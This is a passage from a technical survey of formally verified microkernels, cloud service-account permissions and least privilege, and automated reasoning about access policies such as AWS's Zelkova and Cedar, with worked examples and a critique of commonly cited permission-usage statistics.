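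A proof of an intransitive policy establishes that everything went through the censor, but not that the censor makes good decisions. Rushby expected a fairly simple censor to reduce leakage to an acceptable rate, the same compromise Lampson had offered for covert channels.

### seL4 and proof by refinement

The first proofs about complete kernels concerned very small ones. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) identifies Kit as the first kernel whose program was verified directly. Kit consisted of about 300 lines of machine language for an imaginary computer.

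seL4, which Klein and a team mostly at the Australian research institute NICTA verified in 2009, was a kernel for real use. It is a microkernel, meaning that it leaves file systems, device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs outside it. It gives out access by capabilities, as Dennis and Van Horn had proposed. The verified version had 8,700 lines of C, the usual programming language for kernels, and 600 lines of assembly code.

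The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The part that decides which program runs next looks like this:

1. The abstract specification allows the kernel to pick any program that is ready to run, or to idle.
2. The executable specification, which the team generated from a prototype, searches the queues from the highest priority to the lowest and takes the first program that is ready.
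3. The C code carries out the same search with pointers and arrays.

A lower level refines a higher one if the higher level allows everything the lower one can do. Level 1 allows picking any ready program, so level 2 can refine it by picking the ready program with the highest priority. If the C code ever picked a program that was still waiting for a message, the refinement would fail.

To prove refinement for every possible run, the team defined a relation R that links each state s of the lower level to a matching state σ of the higher one. They then showed that the match survives every step:

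> if R(σ, s) holds and the lower level can go from s to s′, then the higher level can go from σ to some σ′ such that R(σ′, s′) holds

The C code refines the abstract specification because it refines the executable one, which in turn refines the abstract one. In this proof, ordinary programs can do anything to the memory they have access to, so the result covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. Therefore, if the proof's assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or take it over by passing it a malformed argument.

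Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are facts that every kernel operation must preserve. One is that every reference the kernel might follow leads to an object of the expected type. Programs can delete objects and reuse the memory for something else, so the team had to prove that no deletion leaves behind a reference the kernel could still follow.

The proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could use. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. The proof was 200,000 lines long and written for Isabelle, a program that checks each step. Isabelle users can write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof, and the team removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

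Student projects and work on porting the kernel to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code checked for a null value instead. According to Klein and colleagues, many of these small mistakes could have crashed the kernel or created a security vulnerability. The earlier stage of the proof, which compared the two specifications, had led to some 500 changes, about half of them to correct design bugs.

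Changing a verified kernel can take little work or a great deal. The team took a day to add a call that combined several existing ones, and less than a week to update the proof. They also added a new kind of capability that a program can use only once, to reply to a message. This changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions throughout the proof, and verifying the kernel again took about a person-year.

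The 2009 paper concedes that the proof shows only that the code has the same faults as the specification, but argues that the specification is a third the size of the code and easier to reason about. The team's next proofs addressed the remaining question of whether a kernel that follows the specification keeps programs apart.

### Integrity and correct configuration

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) brings these later results together. In 2011 the team proved two theorems about access. Both start from a policy, a diagram that sorts programs and memory into labelled groups, with arrows for the rights one group has over another, such as Read, Write and Grant. Grant lets one group pass capabilities to another. A kernel state conforms to the policy if nothing in it holds more authority than the diagram shows.

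The first theorem, authority confinement, is that if the state conforms to the policy before a program calls the kernel, it still conforms afterwards. Whether this holds is a version of the question that Harrison and colleagues had proved undecidable in general. The seL4 team could answer it because they required that the policy have no Grant arrows between different groups and that the calling program not control another group. The second theorem, integrity, is that a program's call can change only what the policy allows that program to change. The two theorems can be applied to each call in turn, so they cover a run of any length.

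Suppose the tool runner and the weight store of the document assistant ran in separate groups on seL4. What the theorems guarantee depends on how the engineers set them up:

| Configuration | What follows for the weights |
|---|---|
| The tool runner has no capability for the weights' memory, and the policy shows none | The tool runner cannot change them, whatever code it runs |
| An engineer gives it a Write capability and records this in the policy | The theorems hold, but they allow the tool runner to overwrite the weights |
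| An engineer gives it a Write capability and forgets to record it | The theorems do not apply, because the state does not conform to the policy |
| The policy lets the retrieval index grant capabilities to the tool runner | Authority confinement does not apply, because the tool runner's authority may grow |

The kernel works correctly in all four cases. To reduce the risk of the third, the team built a program that sets up a system from a written list of who should hold which capability, and worked on proving that the resulting system matches the list. The second case is a mistake in the list itself, which no proof about the kernel can reveal.

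Even a correctly configured program can become a confused deputy. Rajani and colleagues showed that capabilities stop only some confused deputy attacks, although Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, writes that the kernel is not prone to them because it uses capabilities.

The team proved these two theorems in only 7.4 person-months because it could work with the abstract specification. Refinement then extended the results to the C code.

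### Information flow and the compiled program

The proof of confidentiality, which the team published in 2013, was harder. Comparing memory before and after a program runs can show whether it was changed, but not whether it was read. The proof therefore has to compare two runs, as noninterference does. Roughly, it starts with two machine states that look the same to one partition, and to any running partition that is allowed to send it information, but that may differ in any way elsewhere. After one step from each state, the results must still look the same to the first partition.

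Refinement caused an unexpected problem, because a valid refinement can still leak secrets. If a specification allows a visible variable to be either 0 or 1, an implementation can set it to match a bit of another partition's secret data without violating the specification. The team therefore had to remove from the specification every choice whose outcome a partition could see. This work, including repairs to the earlier proofs, took 18.5 person-months. The confidentiality proofs took 20.4, and changes to the scheduler took 1.8. Klein and colleagues estimated in 2014 that proving the same property directly about the C code would have required at least 20 person-years.

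The scheduler had to change because the original could choose the next partition based on what other partitions were doing. The new one cycles through the partitions in a fixed order. The theorem also sets conditions beyond those on the access policy. Only the timer may interrupt the processor, so drivers for other devices must repeatedly check whether anything has happened. No partition may have the authority to destroy something it shares with another, since the other could notice the loss. Devices may not write directly to memory, a ban the British kernel had imposed three decades earlier. The proof does not cover timing leaks.

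The 2009 proof covered seL4's C code, but a processor runs the binary code that a compiler produces from it, and a compiler is much larger than seL4 and probably has bugs. In 2013 the team closed this gap with a tool that automatically proves that the binary code does what the C code does, which removed the compiler from the trusted computing base. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, specifies that this works when the compiler applies moderate optimisation. According to the 2014 overview, the proofs still assumed that the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware were correct.

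### CertiKOS, Komodo and SeKVM

The seL4 team had simplified their task by using one processor and running the kernel with interrupts mostly switched off, so almost nothing else happened while it ran. On a machine with several processors, two can run kernel code at once. If both read a counter as 5, add one and write back 6, one addition is lost. Programmers prevent this with locks, which make one processor wait while another finishes, but events in a kernel with many locks can still happen in an enormous number of orders.

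CertiKOS, which Gu, Shao and colleagues at Yale University presented in 2016, was the first general-purpose kernel of this kind with a complete proof that its code follows its specification. It has about 6,500 lines of C and assembly code and runs on ordinary multi-processor machines. The team built the proof in layers. They first proved that a lock works, which let them treat whatever a program does while holding the lock as a single step in the next layer. This way, they never had to consider every possible order of events in the whole kernel at once.

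Komodo addressed a different threat, a hostile operating system. An enclave is a protected area of memory that even the operating system cannot read. Intel had built enclaves into its processors, where outsiders could not inspect the mechanism and flaws could be hard to fix. In 2017 Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues kept only the basic protections in hardware and managed enclaves with a small program called a monitor, written in verified Arm assembly code. They proved that the monitor follows its specification and protects the confidentiality and integrity of enclaves against the operating system. Because the monitor is software, its developers can add features or fix mistakes without a new processor.

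SeKVM (2021) applied verification to KVM, a hypervisor built into Linux and already in wide use. KVM relies on the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines of code. Li, Nieh and colleagues at Columbia University split KVM in two. A core of a few thousand lines controls the virtual machines' memory and processor state. Everything else, including Linux with its drivers, runs outside the core and cannot access the virtual machines' memory unless they share it. The team could then prove confidentiality and integrity for the whole hypervisor by verifying the core alone. Barthe notes that the proofs also cover relaxed memory, which matters because modern processors may reorder a program's reads and writes.

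The split limits what SeKVM can guarantee. Linux still handles the disk and the network, so a virtual machine has to encrypt anything it sends through them. Linux also controls when each virtual machine runs and could keep one from ever running. The operating system has the same power over an enclave in Komodo, so neither system guarantees availability.

### Shrinking the trusted part

All of these projects made the trusted part small before trying to prove anything about it. Rushby took the security policy out of the kernel, seL4 left out drivers and file systems, Komodo excluded the operating system, and SeKVM excluded almost all of Linux. Size matters so much, according to Heiser, because verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Splitting the software into independent modules reduces the effort, but the parts of a microkernel depend on each other too closely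 to split.

Some of the functions that designers move out of the kernel must still be trustworthy. However good the kernel is, Rushby's printer server must not mix up two people's documents, and the censor must catch hidden messages. A small kernel allows engineers to examine each of these programs separately, but it also leaves them a lot to build. seL4 comes with no file system or networking and almost no drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Most successful products that use it have come from its creators' collaborators or from companies that hired several of the creators' graduates.

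Heiser reports that by March 2026, seL4 had 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code and well over a million lines of proof. It was used in military systems and electric cars. In 2021, the American defence research agency DARPA invited participants at a hacking conference to take over a drone running seL4, and none succeeded. A few days of attacks are much weaker evidence than the proofs, but they tested a complete system, including the hardware and configuration.

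The proofs advanced further in 2026. The seL4 Foundation announced that a proof of confidentiality had completed the set of security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors. This work extended the proofs to the virtual processors that seL4 provides when it acts as a hypervisor. The foundation also announced a proof of functional correctness, on RISC-V processors, for a previously unverified version of seL4 that can strictly limit each program's processor time. Developers need this version when an urgent task, such as controlling a car, shares a processor with less important ones.

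The proofs still apply only to a single processor core, and they leave out timing. They also exclude start-up, debugging interfaces and the hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* page. The kernel's developers audited some of this unproved code for release 17.0.0 in 2026 and fixed security problems in it and in versions of the kernel without proofs. Anthropic had reported a number of these problems.

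## 2006 to 2025: service accounts in the cloud and how their permissions are decided

Isolation keeps programs out of each other's memory, but most programs also need things stored elsewhere, such as files and databases. Amazon began renting out storage and computers over the internet in 2006. At first each customer account had a single key, which gave complete control of the account. A program that made nightly backups needed that key and could also have used it to delete the customer's website.

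AWS gave programs their own identities in May 2011, according to AWS's *Happy 10th Birthday* (2021). Its new service, Identity and Access Management (IAM), let customers create a separate user for each person or application, and a new user had no permissions. In an example from the launch announcement, AWS's *IAM*, an application user called "backup" receives permission for every action on every file in the account's storage, including deletion, which a program that only makes copies doesn't need.

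### From stored keys to temporary credentials

Each IAM user had an access key, which the customer had to copy into the application. Programmers often wrote the key into the code, so every copy of the code contained the key. AWS later published search patterns for finding these keys and warned customers that they probably did not know where a key had been copied or who was using it. To replace a key safely, a customer had to move the application to new machines, shut down the old ones and only then deactivate the old key.

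In June 2012 AWS introduced roles for virtual machines. A role has permissions, like a user, but no permanent credentials. Samuelsson, in *IAM roles for EC2 instances*, compares it to a job in a hotel. Sally, a housekeeper, cleans guest rooms every day, but during the yearly fire drill she takes on the role of safety officer, which gives her access to every room. A program takes on a role as follows:

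1. An administrator creates the role, gives it permissions and starts a virtual machine with it.
2. AWS authenticates the machine and issues temporary credentials for the role.
3. The program fetches these credentials from the metadata service, a local address where a virtual machine can look up information about itself.
4. AWS supplies new credentials several times a day, before the old ones expire.

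A stolen temporary credential can work for hours, whereas a stolen key could work for years. But Sumo Logic's *Pragmatic AWS principle of least privilege with IAM* warns that any user of the machine can fetch valid credentials with one web request. Every program on the machine therefore shares the role's permissions. A web server that fetches any address a visitor supplies can become a confused deputy, fetching the credentials for that visitor.

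### Workload identity

When one machine runs dozens of programs, each program needs its own identity. With workload identity, the platform examines a program while it runs and issues an identity based on what it finds, which avoids the problem of where to store a password for each one.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a widely used set of specifications for doing this, and SPIRE is software that implements them. Suppose the document assistant has an embedding job, a program that converts each document into lists of numbers so that the retrieval index can find passages with similar meanings. The job would get its identity in five steps:

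1. **Registration.** An administrator records the job's identity on the SPIRE server, along with the conditions a program must meet to receive it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* calls this record a registration entry.
2. **Checking the machine.** The server verifies the computer on which the job runs. The evidence, according to the security company Palo Alto Networks, can include the cloud provider's identifier for the machine or a signature from a security chip.
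3. **Checking the program.** The job asks an agent for its identity. (In SPIRE, an agent is a small helper program on each machine, not a language model.) The agent checks facts about the job, such as a hash of its program file, which would change if anyone altered the file.
4. **Issue.** If everything matches, the server signs a short-lived identity document and the agent delivers it. The agent also renews it automatically, as the access-management company Teleport explains.
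5. **Exchange.** The job presents the document to a cloud provider, which verifies the signature and returns a temporary credential for a role.

The document can be a certificate or a token. SPIFFE recommends certificates wherever possible, because anyone who intercepts a token can use it to impersonate the job. Using a certificate also requires the matching private key, which never travels over the network. Sometimes a proxy between two programs makes a token the only option.

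These checks establish which program is running but not whether it is behaving well. An embedding job with a security flaw keeps the same hash and identity after an attacker exploits it. The SPIRE server also becomes part of the trusted computing base, because anyone who controls it can sign an identity for any program. Companies have begun to issue identities like these to AI agents.

The exchange in the last step also works between companies. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, runs automated jobs called workflows that test or publish it. A workflow that uploaded files to AWS used to need a stored AWS key. Now GitHub can sign a token that describes the workflow, and AWS compares the description with the role's trust policy, which lists who may take on the role. The policy must also check where the token came from, because GitHub signs tokens for millions of strangers'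 workflows too. Since May 2026, according to AWS's *Document history for IAM*, it can do this by checking either the token's subject, which normally includes the repository (a project's collection of files), or the workflow file. Dark Reading's *AWS Focuses on Identity Access Management at re:Inforce* (2022) describes a similar service that AWS launched that year for servers in a company's own building.

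### How AWS decides a request

Once AWS knows who is asking, it has to decide whether to allow the request. It made a couple of thousand of these decisions per second in 2011 and more than 400 million per second in 2021. Several people may have written policies that affect the same request, including the owner of the file, the administrator of the account and the head of security for the whole company. AWS (2025) gives the order in which its software considers them for a request within one account:

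1. **Explicit denials.** The software searches every applicable policy for a statement that denies the request. If it finds one, the answer is Deny.
2. **Resource control policies.** These are company-wide limits on what anyone may do to the resources in an account. If the company uses them and none allows the request, the answer is Deny.
3. **Service control policies.** These are company-wide limits on what the principals in an account may do. Again, if the company uses them and none allows the request, the answer is Deny.
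4. **Resource-based policies.** The owner of a resource, such as a file store, can attach a policy to it that names who may use it. Permission here can be enough to allow the request immediately.
5. **Identity-based policies.** These belong to the user or role making the request. If neither these nor a resource-based policy allows the request, the answer is Deny.
6. **Permissions boundary.** This is an optional upper limit on one user or role. If there is one and it doesn't include the request, the answer is Deny.
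7. **Session policy.** A program can accept a further limit when it takes on a role. If there is one and it doesn't include the request, the answer is Deny. Otherwise the answer is Allow.

The account's root user, who has full access from the start, is an exception to denial by default.

Only resource-based and identity-based policies can grant anything. The other kinds can only limit what those two grant. For a role, let I be the set of requests its identity-based policies allow and R the set that resource-based policies allow it. Let B, S and C be the sets allowed by the boundary, the session policy and the company-wide policies, and let D be the set of explicit denials. Then:

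> allowed = ((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ S ∩ C) − D

If the role has no boundary, B contains every request, and the same goes for S and C. The formula changes if a resource-based policy names one session of the role, meaning a single temporary use of it, instead of the role itself:

> allowed = (((I ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ R) ∩ C) − D

In this case, the boundary and the session policy do not limit R. The rules for encryption keys and roles are stricter, because the key's policy or the role's trust policy must allow the request, whatever other policies permit. Nobody can work this out by hand for thousands of policies, so AWS has built tools that prove what a set of policies allows.

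### Four requests from an embedding job

Suppose the embedding job's role has three rules:

- **Allowance:** any action on any file in the store called "company-data".
- **Permissions boundary:** reading and writing files in any store, and nothing else.
- **Explicit denial:** no action of any kind on the payroll folder in "company-data".

There are no other policies. The job then makes four requests:

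| Request | Denied explicitly? | In the allowance? | Within the boundary? | AWS's answer | Answer with the allowance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a contract in "company-data" | No | Yes | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Read the payroll folder in "company-data" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deny | Allow |
| Delete a contract in "company-data" | No | Yes | No | Deny | Allow |
| Read a complaint in "customer-data" | No | No | Yes | Deny | Deny |

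The boundary covers reading in every store, but the job still can't read the complaint because a boundary doesn't grant permissions. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user named Shirley, whose boundary covers three services. Her only permission is for a fourth, so she can't do anything.

Suppose someone attaches a policy to "company-data" that lets the job's current session delete files and read the payroll folder. The job can then delete files, because the boundary only omits deletion, and an omission does not limit permission granted directly to a session. The job still can't read the payroll folder, because that denial is explicit. An administrator who wants a limit that no later policy can override therefore needs an explicit denial.

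Boundaries are useful for delegation. In AWS's example, an administrator named María lets Zhang create new users only if he gives each one a boundary that she has written. When he forgets, AWS refuses to create the user. Zhang has no access to the company's file stores, but he can create a user who does, so AWS warns that María is in effect trusting him with the files. Harrison and colleagues considered the same problem in 1976 when they asked what an access matrix could become.

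### The additive rules of Kubernetes

Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines, has a simpler system for deciding who may use its controls. An administrator writes roles, each of which lists permitted actions, and binds them to service accounts. There are no explicit denials and no boundaries. If an account has roles R₁ to Rₙ, then:

> allowed = R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ

The last column of the table shows what additive rules like those in Kubernetes would do with the embedding job's allowance, although Kubernetes does not manage file stores on AWS. The job could read the salaries and delete the contracts. To get the same results as AWS, the administrator would have to allow only reading and writing, list every folder except payroll, and update the list whenever someone created a new folder.

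An advantage of Kubernetes's simpler system is that deleting a rule can never give anyone more access. On AWS, an administrator who deletes the payroll denial while tidying up lets the job read the salaries. AWS points out that removing a boundary can also increase access. But if an account has too much access in Kubernetes, an administrator can't add a rule to block it. They have to find every role that grants the access and change or unbind it, which may affect other programs that need the same role.

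### Broad defaults, shared accounts and forgotten permissions

Administrators can set up least privilege in all of these systems, but often don't. One reason is that platforms assign default permissions when administrators don't choose any. For years, Google Cloud automatically gave the default service account in many projects the Editor role, which can change or delete most things in the project. In Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, more than 60% of Google Cloud projects had service accounts with the Editor role or the more powerful Owner role. Some accounts had received the role directly, and others had inherited it from the folder or organisation above the project.

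Shared accounts can also give programs permissions they don't need. Kubernetes programs run in groups called namespaces, and each namespace has a default service account that its programs use unless someone specifies another. The account starts with almost no permissions, but if an administrator gives it one that the embedding job needs, every other program using the account gets that permission too.

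Wildcards, which match every action or every resource, save the work of finding out what a program needs. Microsoft found that more than 70% of AWS accounts had at least one virtual machine that could access every file store in the account. Developers also ask for every permission a program might ever use so that they won't have to ask again, according to Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use*.

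Finally, permissions remain in place after they are no longer needed. Microsoft counted ten times as many identities for programs and machines as for people, and more than 80% of the program and machine identities had not used any permission in the previous 90 days. An abandoned script has no manager to ask for its account to be closed, as a departing employee usually does.

### Where the 1% figure comes from

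*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a Microsoft blog post (2023) for its figure that 1% of permissions are used. The figure originates in the 2023 report that the post announces. Microsoft drew on "over 500 risk assessments" of organisations using its own cloud, Amazon's and Google's, but did not explain how it chose the organisations or calculated the percentage. The report also promotes a Microsoft product that finds and removes unused permissions.

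The 1% figure depends heavily on the missing formula. Suppose a company has an administrator's account that holds all 40,000 available permissions and uses 100, and a service account that holds ten and uses all ten. Pooling the permissions, the company uses 110 out of 40,010, or about 0.3%. Averaging the two accounts' percentages gives about 50%. Microsoft classified more than half of all identities as "super admins" with access to everything, so these accounts probably have a large effect on the 1% figure. In that case, the figure would mostly reflect the number of administrators, and an ordinary service account's permissions might be much closer to what it needs.

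Other figures are also low, but they are hard to compare. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. The security company Permiso reported in 2022 that users and roles used 5.3% of theirs. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) found that 2% were used, out of 51,000 permissions granted across 209 million identities. That is double the 2023 figure, but the two may not be comparable, because 51,000 permissions among 209 million identities must be a count of different kinds of permission, and the 2023 figure may not be. All these numbers come from companies that sell security products. They make it very likely that large surpluses are common, but we can't work out from them how large a typical program's surplus is.

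### Where the 99.8% figure comes from

The claim that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had too many permissions has a much better documented source, *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (2022). Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues searched a public archive of GitHub activity from 2019 to July 2021 for actions by the bot account that workflows use, and found 326,410 repositories. They removed copies of other repositories and those without workflow files, which left 213,854 repositories with 447,238 workflows.

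They then checked whether each file contained a "permissions" field. A workflow without one got GitHub's default permissions, which let it change the repository's code. Only 900 files, or 0.2%, had the field, and the researchers counted the other 99.8% as over-privileged. Of the 900, 62% limited the workflow to read access.

The study measured how many people had left a broad default in place. It is strong evidence that almost nobody changes a default, but it does not show that 99.8% of workflows could have managed without write access. Some workflows need to write, for example to publish a new version of a program. The sample probably contains more of these than usual, because the researchers could find only repositories where a workflow had done something visible. Developers had also had little time to start using the field, which GitHub had introduced in April 2021.

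GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, did not let workflows change code unless a developer set up a separate key. GitHub's default of letting them do so was risky because workflows run plugins written by outsiders, and 97% of the repositories used at least one plugin from a creator GitHub had not verified. Koishybayev and colleagues built a plugin that used the default permission to add a new workflow to the repository that ran it. They also describe a real plugin that turned issues, which are comments reporting a problem, into blog posts. A flaw in it allowed an attacker to hide commands in an issue, and with the default permission those commands could change the project's code.

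Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, later followed 18,938 workflows in popular, active projects. The share with no declared permissions fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024. The 84.7% can't be compared directly with the earlier 99.8%, because the projects were different. Only 9.5% of workflows set permissions separately for each job, as GitHub recommends. GitHub made read-only access the default for new accounts in early 2023 but left existing accounts unchanged. All the projects in this study were older than that, so the improvement came mainly from developers editing their files one at a time, whereas changing the default protects every new project at once.

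### Trimming permissions from usage logs

AWS acknowledges that it can be difficult to find out which permissions a program needs. Since April 2021, it has offered software that drafts a policy based on the permissions a role has used. The customer chooses the role and a range of dates. The software finds the permissions the role used in the account's activity logs for those dates and includes only those in the draft. The customer can edit the draft before attaching it to the role. AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* suggests generating a policy this way before an application goes into production.

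The method works well for a program that does the same thing every day, but badly for rare actions. If the hotel trimmed Sally's permissions using a 90-day log, there would be about a 75% chance that the log contained no fire drill, and she would lose access to the rooms she has to check. Emergencies are worse because nobody can time the log to include them. If a company has to restore its files from backup once every two years on average, at random times, the chance that 90 days pass without a restoration is e^(−90/730), or about 88%. Logs from before an application goes into production can also miss emergency actions, since testers may never have simulated a failure.

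The embedding job could run into the same trouble. On most nights it reads only new documents. But when the company switches embedding models, the job must reread the whole archive, because lists of numbers from two models are not comparable. If an administrator has reduced its access to the archive, the job fails partway through and the assistant can no longer find old contracts. This failure is visible and easy to fix, unlike a missing permission to restore backups.

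A policy drafted from logs can also grant too much access, because logs record what a program did, whether or not it should have done it. If a bug made the embedding job open the payroll folder during the chosen dates, the draft policy will allow the job to open that folder.

Basing permissions on a longer log accounts for more rare events, but it also keeps permissions that the program stopped needing months ago. On AWS, an administrator can explicitly deny a permission that looks unnecessary before removing it. If something breaks, deleting the denial restores access immediately. Microsoft recommends granting high-risk permissions only on request, for a limited time and with approval, although this is little help if the approver is asleep when the permission is needed. An alternative is a separate emergency role, like Sally's role as safety officer, which a program or person takes on only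 when needed. That role would be unused for most of the year, so its permissions would be classed as surplus in a count like Microsoft's.

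## 2018 to 2026: proving what an access policy allows

However an administrator arrives at a policy, somebody has to check it, usually by reading it and trying a few requests. Mistakes can survive both. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing application with one rule: people may view a photo if they own it, or if it is a PNG or JPEG file that isn't private. To make the rule easier to read, a developer splits it into three:

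1. Permit owners to view their photos.
2. Permit anyone to view PNG and JPEG files.
3. Forbid anyone to view private photos.

A forbid rule overrides every permit rule, so owners can no longer view their own private photos, even though each rule looks right. A stranger who asks for a private photo still gets Deny. The developer can restore the owners' access by deleting rule 3 and adding "unless the photo is private" to rule 2.

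Other mistakes grant too much access. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe a message queue whose policy lets anyone write to it if, "for all values" of the request's source field, the source is a certain topic. A request with no source field has no values that could break the condition, so AWS allows it, and anyone can write to the queue. Without the "for all values" prefix, the policy would be safe. Some customers had programs that searched policies for suspicious wildcards, but such a search can't distinguish these two policies. There are also far too many possible requests to test them all.

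### Turning a policy into a formula

Zelkova, the tool that Backes and colleagues presented in 2018, translates a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. If A₁, A₂ and so on are its allow statements and D₁, D₂ and so on its deny statements, then:

> allowed = (A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Their example is a university course that keeps its files in a folder called cs240. Two policies control who can read them:

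- **Policy X** lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers.
- **Policy Y** lets everyone read `cs240/*`, meaning every file in the folder, but denies students the answers.

Write p for the principal and r for the file. Both policies concern only reading, so we can leave out the action:

> X = (p = students ∧ r = cs240/Exam.pdf) ∨ (p = assistants ∧ (r = cs240/Exam.pdf ∨ r = cs240/Answer.pdf))
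>
> Y = (r begins with cs240/) ∧ ¬(p = students ∧ r = cs240/Answer.pdf)

To find out whether Y allows everything that X allows, Zelkova gives X ∧ ¬Y to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. There are none, because both files named in X are in the folder and X never gives students the answers. This proves that Y is at least as permissive as X. For the opposite comparison, the formula is Y ∧ ¬X, and now the solver can find a counterexample:

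> p = stranger, r = cs240/Answer.pdf

The file is in the folder and the stranger is not a student, so Y allows the request. X doesn't, because it names only students and assistants. The wildcard in Y therefore lets everyone except students read the answers. It also lets students read any other file in the folder, such as the class roster. The 2018 version of Zelkova reported only which policy was more permissive, and its designers planned to add the counterexample later.

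Wildcards also make the problem hard. In the worst case it is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast on every input. Two standard solvers failed to determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. None does, because the first star in the second pattern can match the extra b and the text matched by the first star in the first pattern. AWS wrote a third solver for such patterns and runs all three at once, using whichever answer comes first. In a sample of a million policy questions, 99% took less than 160 milliseconds.

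If every solver runs out of time, the answer is "unknown". AWS's storage service then treats the files as public and blocks access, which is safe but can shut out legitimate users. If a smart lock depended on those files, a solver upgrade that made one query slower could lock someone out of their home. AWS therefore kept an old solver when it added a new one.

### Listing who has access

Zelkova needs something to compare a policy with, and most customers won't write a specification. IAM Access Analyzer, a service that AWS built on Zelkova, lists who has access and leaves the customer to decide whether they should. Suppose a policy allows requests from networks A and B, allows requests from organisation 2, and denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1:

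| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Network B | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Any other | Deny | Allow | Deny |

The service summarises this in three findings: network A has access, organisation 2 has access, and organisation 1 has access from network B. The second finding is slightly too broad, because organisation 2 has no access from network B. The designers accepted this because exceptions would make the findings harder to read, and the list never omits anyone who has access. The service repeats the analysis whenever a policy changes. By 2022, AWS was sending solvers a billion queries a day.

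The answers depend on definitions that people choose. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* that one way to define a "public" policy is as one that allows more than a set number of internet addresses. Under that definition, a policy just below the threshold is not public, even if the customer recognises none of the addresses it allows.

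*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk by practitioners who built a simplified Zelkova, argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for this problem. That may be true for a company with a few plain policies, but an ordinary pattern search would have missed the mistake in the message queue's policy, which had only one condition.

### Several policies at once

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, while AWS often has to combine several. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, give the example of a role called Ace in account 111, which wants to read photos stored in account 222. Access between accounts requires permission from both sides:

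| Case | Ace's own policy | The photo store's policy | Does Ace's policy allow Ace? | Does the store's policy allow Ace? | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Allows account 111 | No | No | Deny |
| B | Allows reading | None | Yes | No | Deny |
| C | Allows reading | Allows account 111 | Yes | No | Allow |

Checking each policy separately gives the same two answers in cases B and C, but AWS's decisions differ. No rule for combining the two answers can therefore be right. In case C, the store's owner trusts account 111, and that account's administrator has delegated the access to Ace. The new tool models this by evaluating the store's policy twice, once for Ace and once for the account. If I and R stand for Ace's policy and the store's policy, and there are no explicit denials, then:

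> allowed = I(Ace) ∧ (R(Ace) ∨ R(account 111))

Barnett and colleagues tested about 1,500 combinations of policies on both their model and the software that makes AWS's access decisions, and found no disagreement. The tests also revealed two cases missing from AWS's public documentation, which AWS then amended. The tool processes 99% of queries within 349 milliseconds. Amazon uses it to find every principal that can reach sensitive customer data, such as health records.

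### Proving the software that decides

These analyses are useful only if the software that decides requests follows the same rules. AWS says its authorization engine, which does this job, now handles over 1.2 billion requests per second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues spent four years replacing the engine with a version written in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The new program has 2,751 lines, plus 11,570 for its specification and proofs. A translator turns it into Java that the engineers who ran the old version could read and review. The proof concerns the Dafny program, so the translator is part of the trusted computing base.

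The specification had to match what the old software did, because customers relied on that behavior. A proof can't establish this match, so the team ran the old and new software on live requests and used only the old software's answers. This revealed rare cases that the specification had missed. The eighth test version agreed with the old software on 10¹⁵ requests, and AWS switched to the new software in 2024. It makes decisions three times as fast.

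### Cedar

AWS's general policy language evolved alongside its customers' needs and was difficult to analyse afterwards. AWS designed Cedar to be analysable from the start. Cedar policies have no side effects and no general loops, and they can search only sets and group memberships. Rego, a popular alternative, is more expressive, but it belongs to a family of languages in which no algorithm can always tell whether two programs are equivalent. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) show in *Cedar* that a solver can always decide whether Cedar policies are equivalent, and that every difference it reports is real.

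Cedar groups can contain other groups but can't form a circle. Without this rule, a solver might return an impossible counterexample in which team A belongs to team B and team B to team A. Adding the rule for all possible groups would prevent such false alarms but make the problem undecidable. Any given policy refers to only a finite number of groups, so Cutler and colleagues state the rule for those groups alone. Comparisons of policies from three sample applications took 75.1 milliseconds on average. The researchers proved on paper that the translation is correct, and AWS has since completed a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

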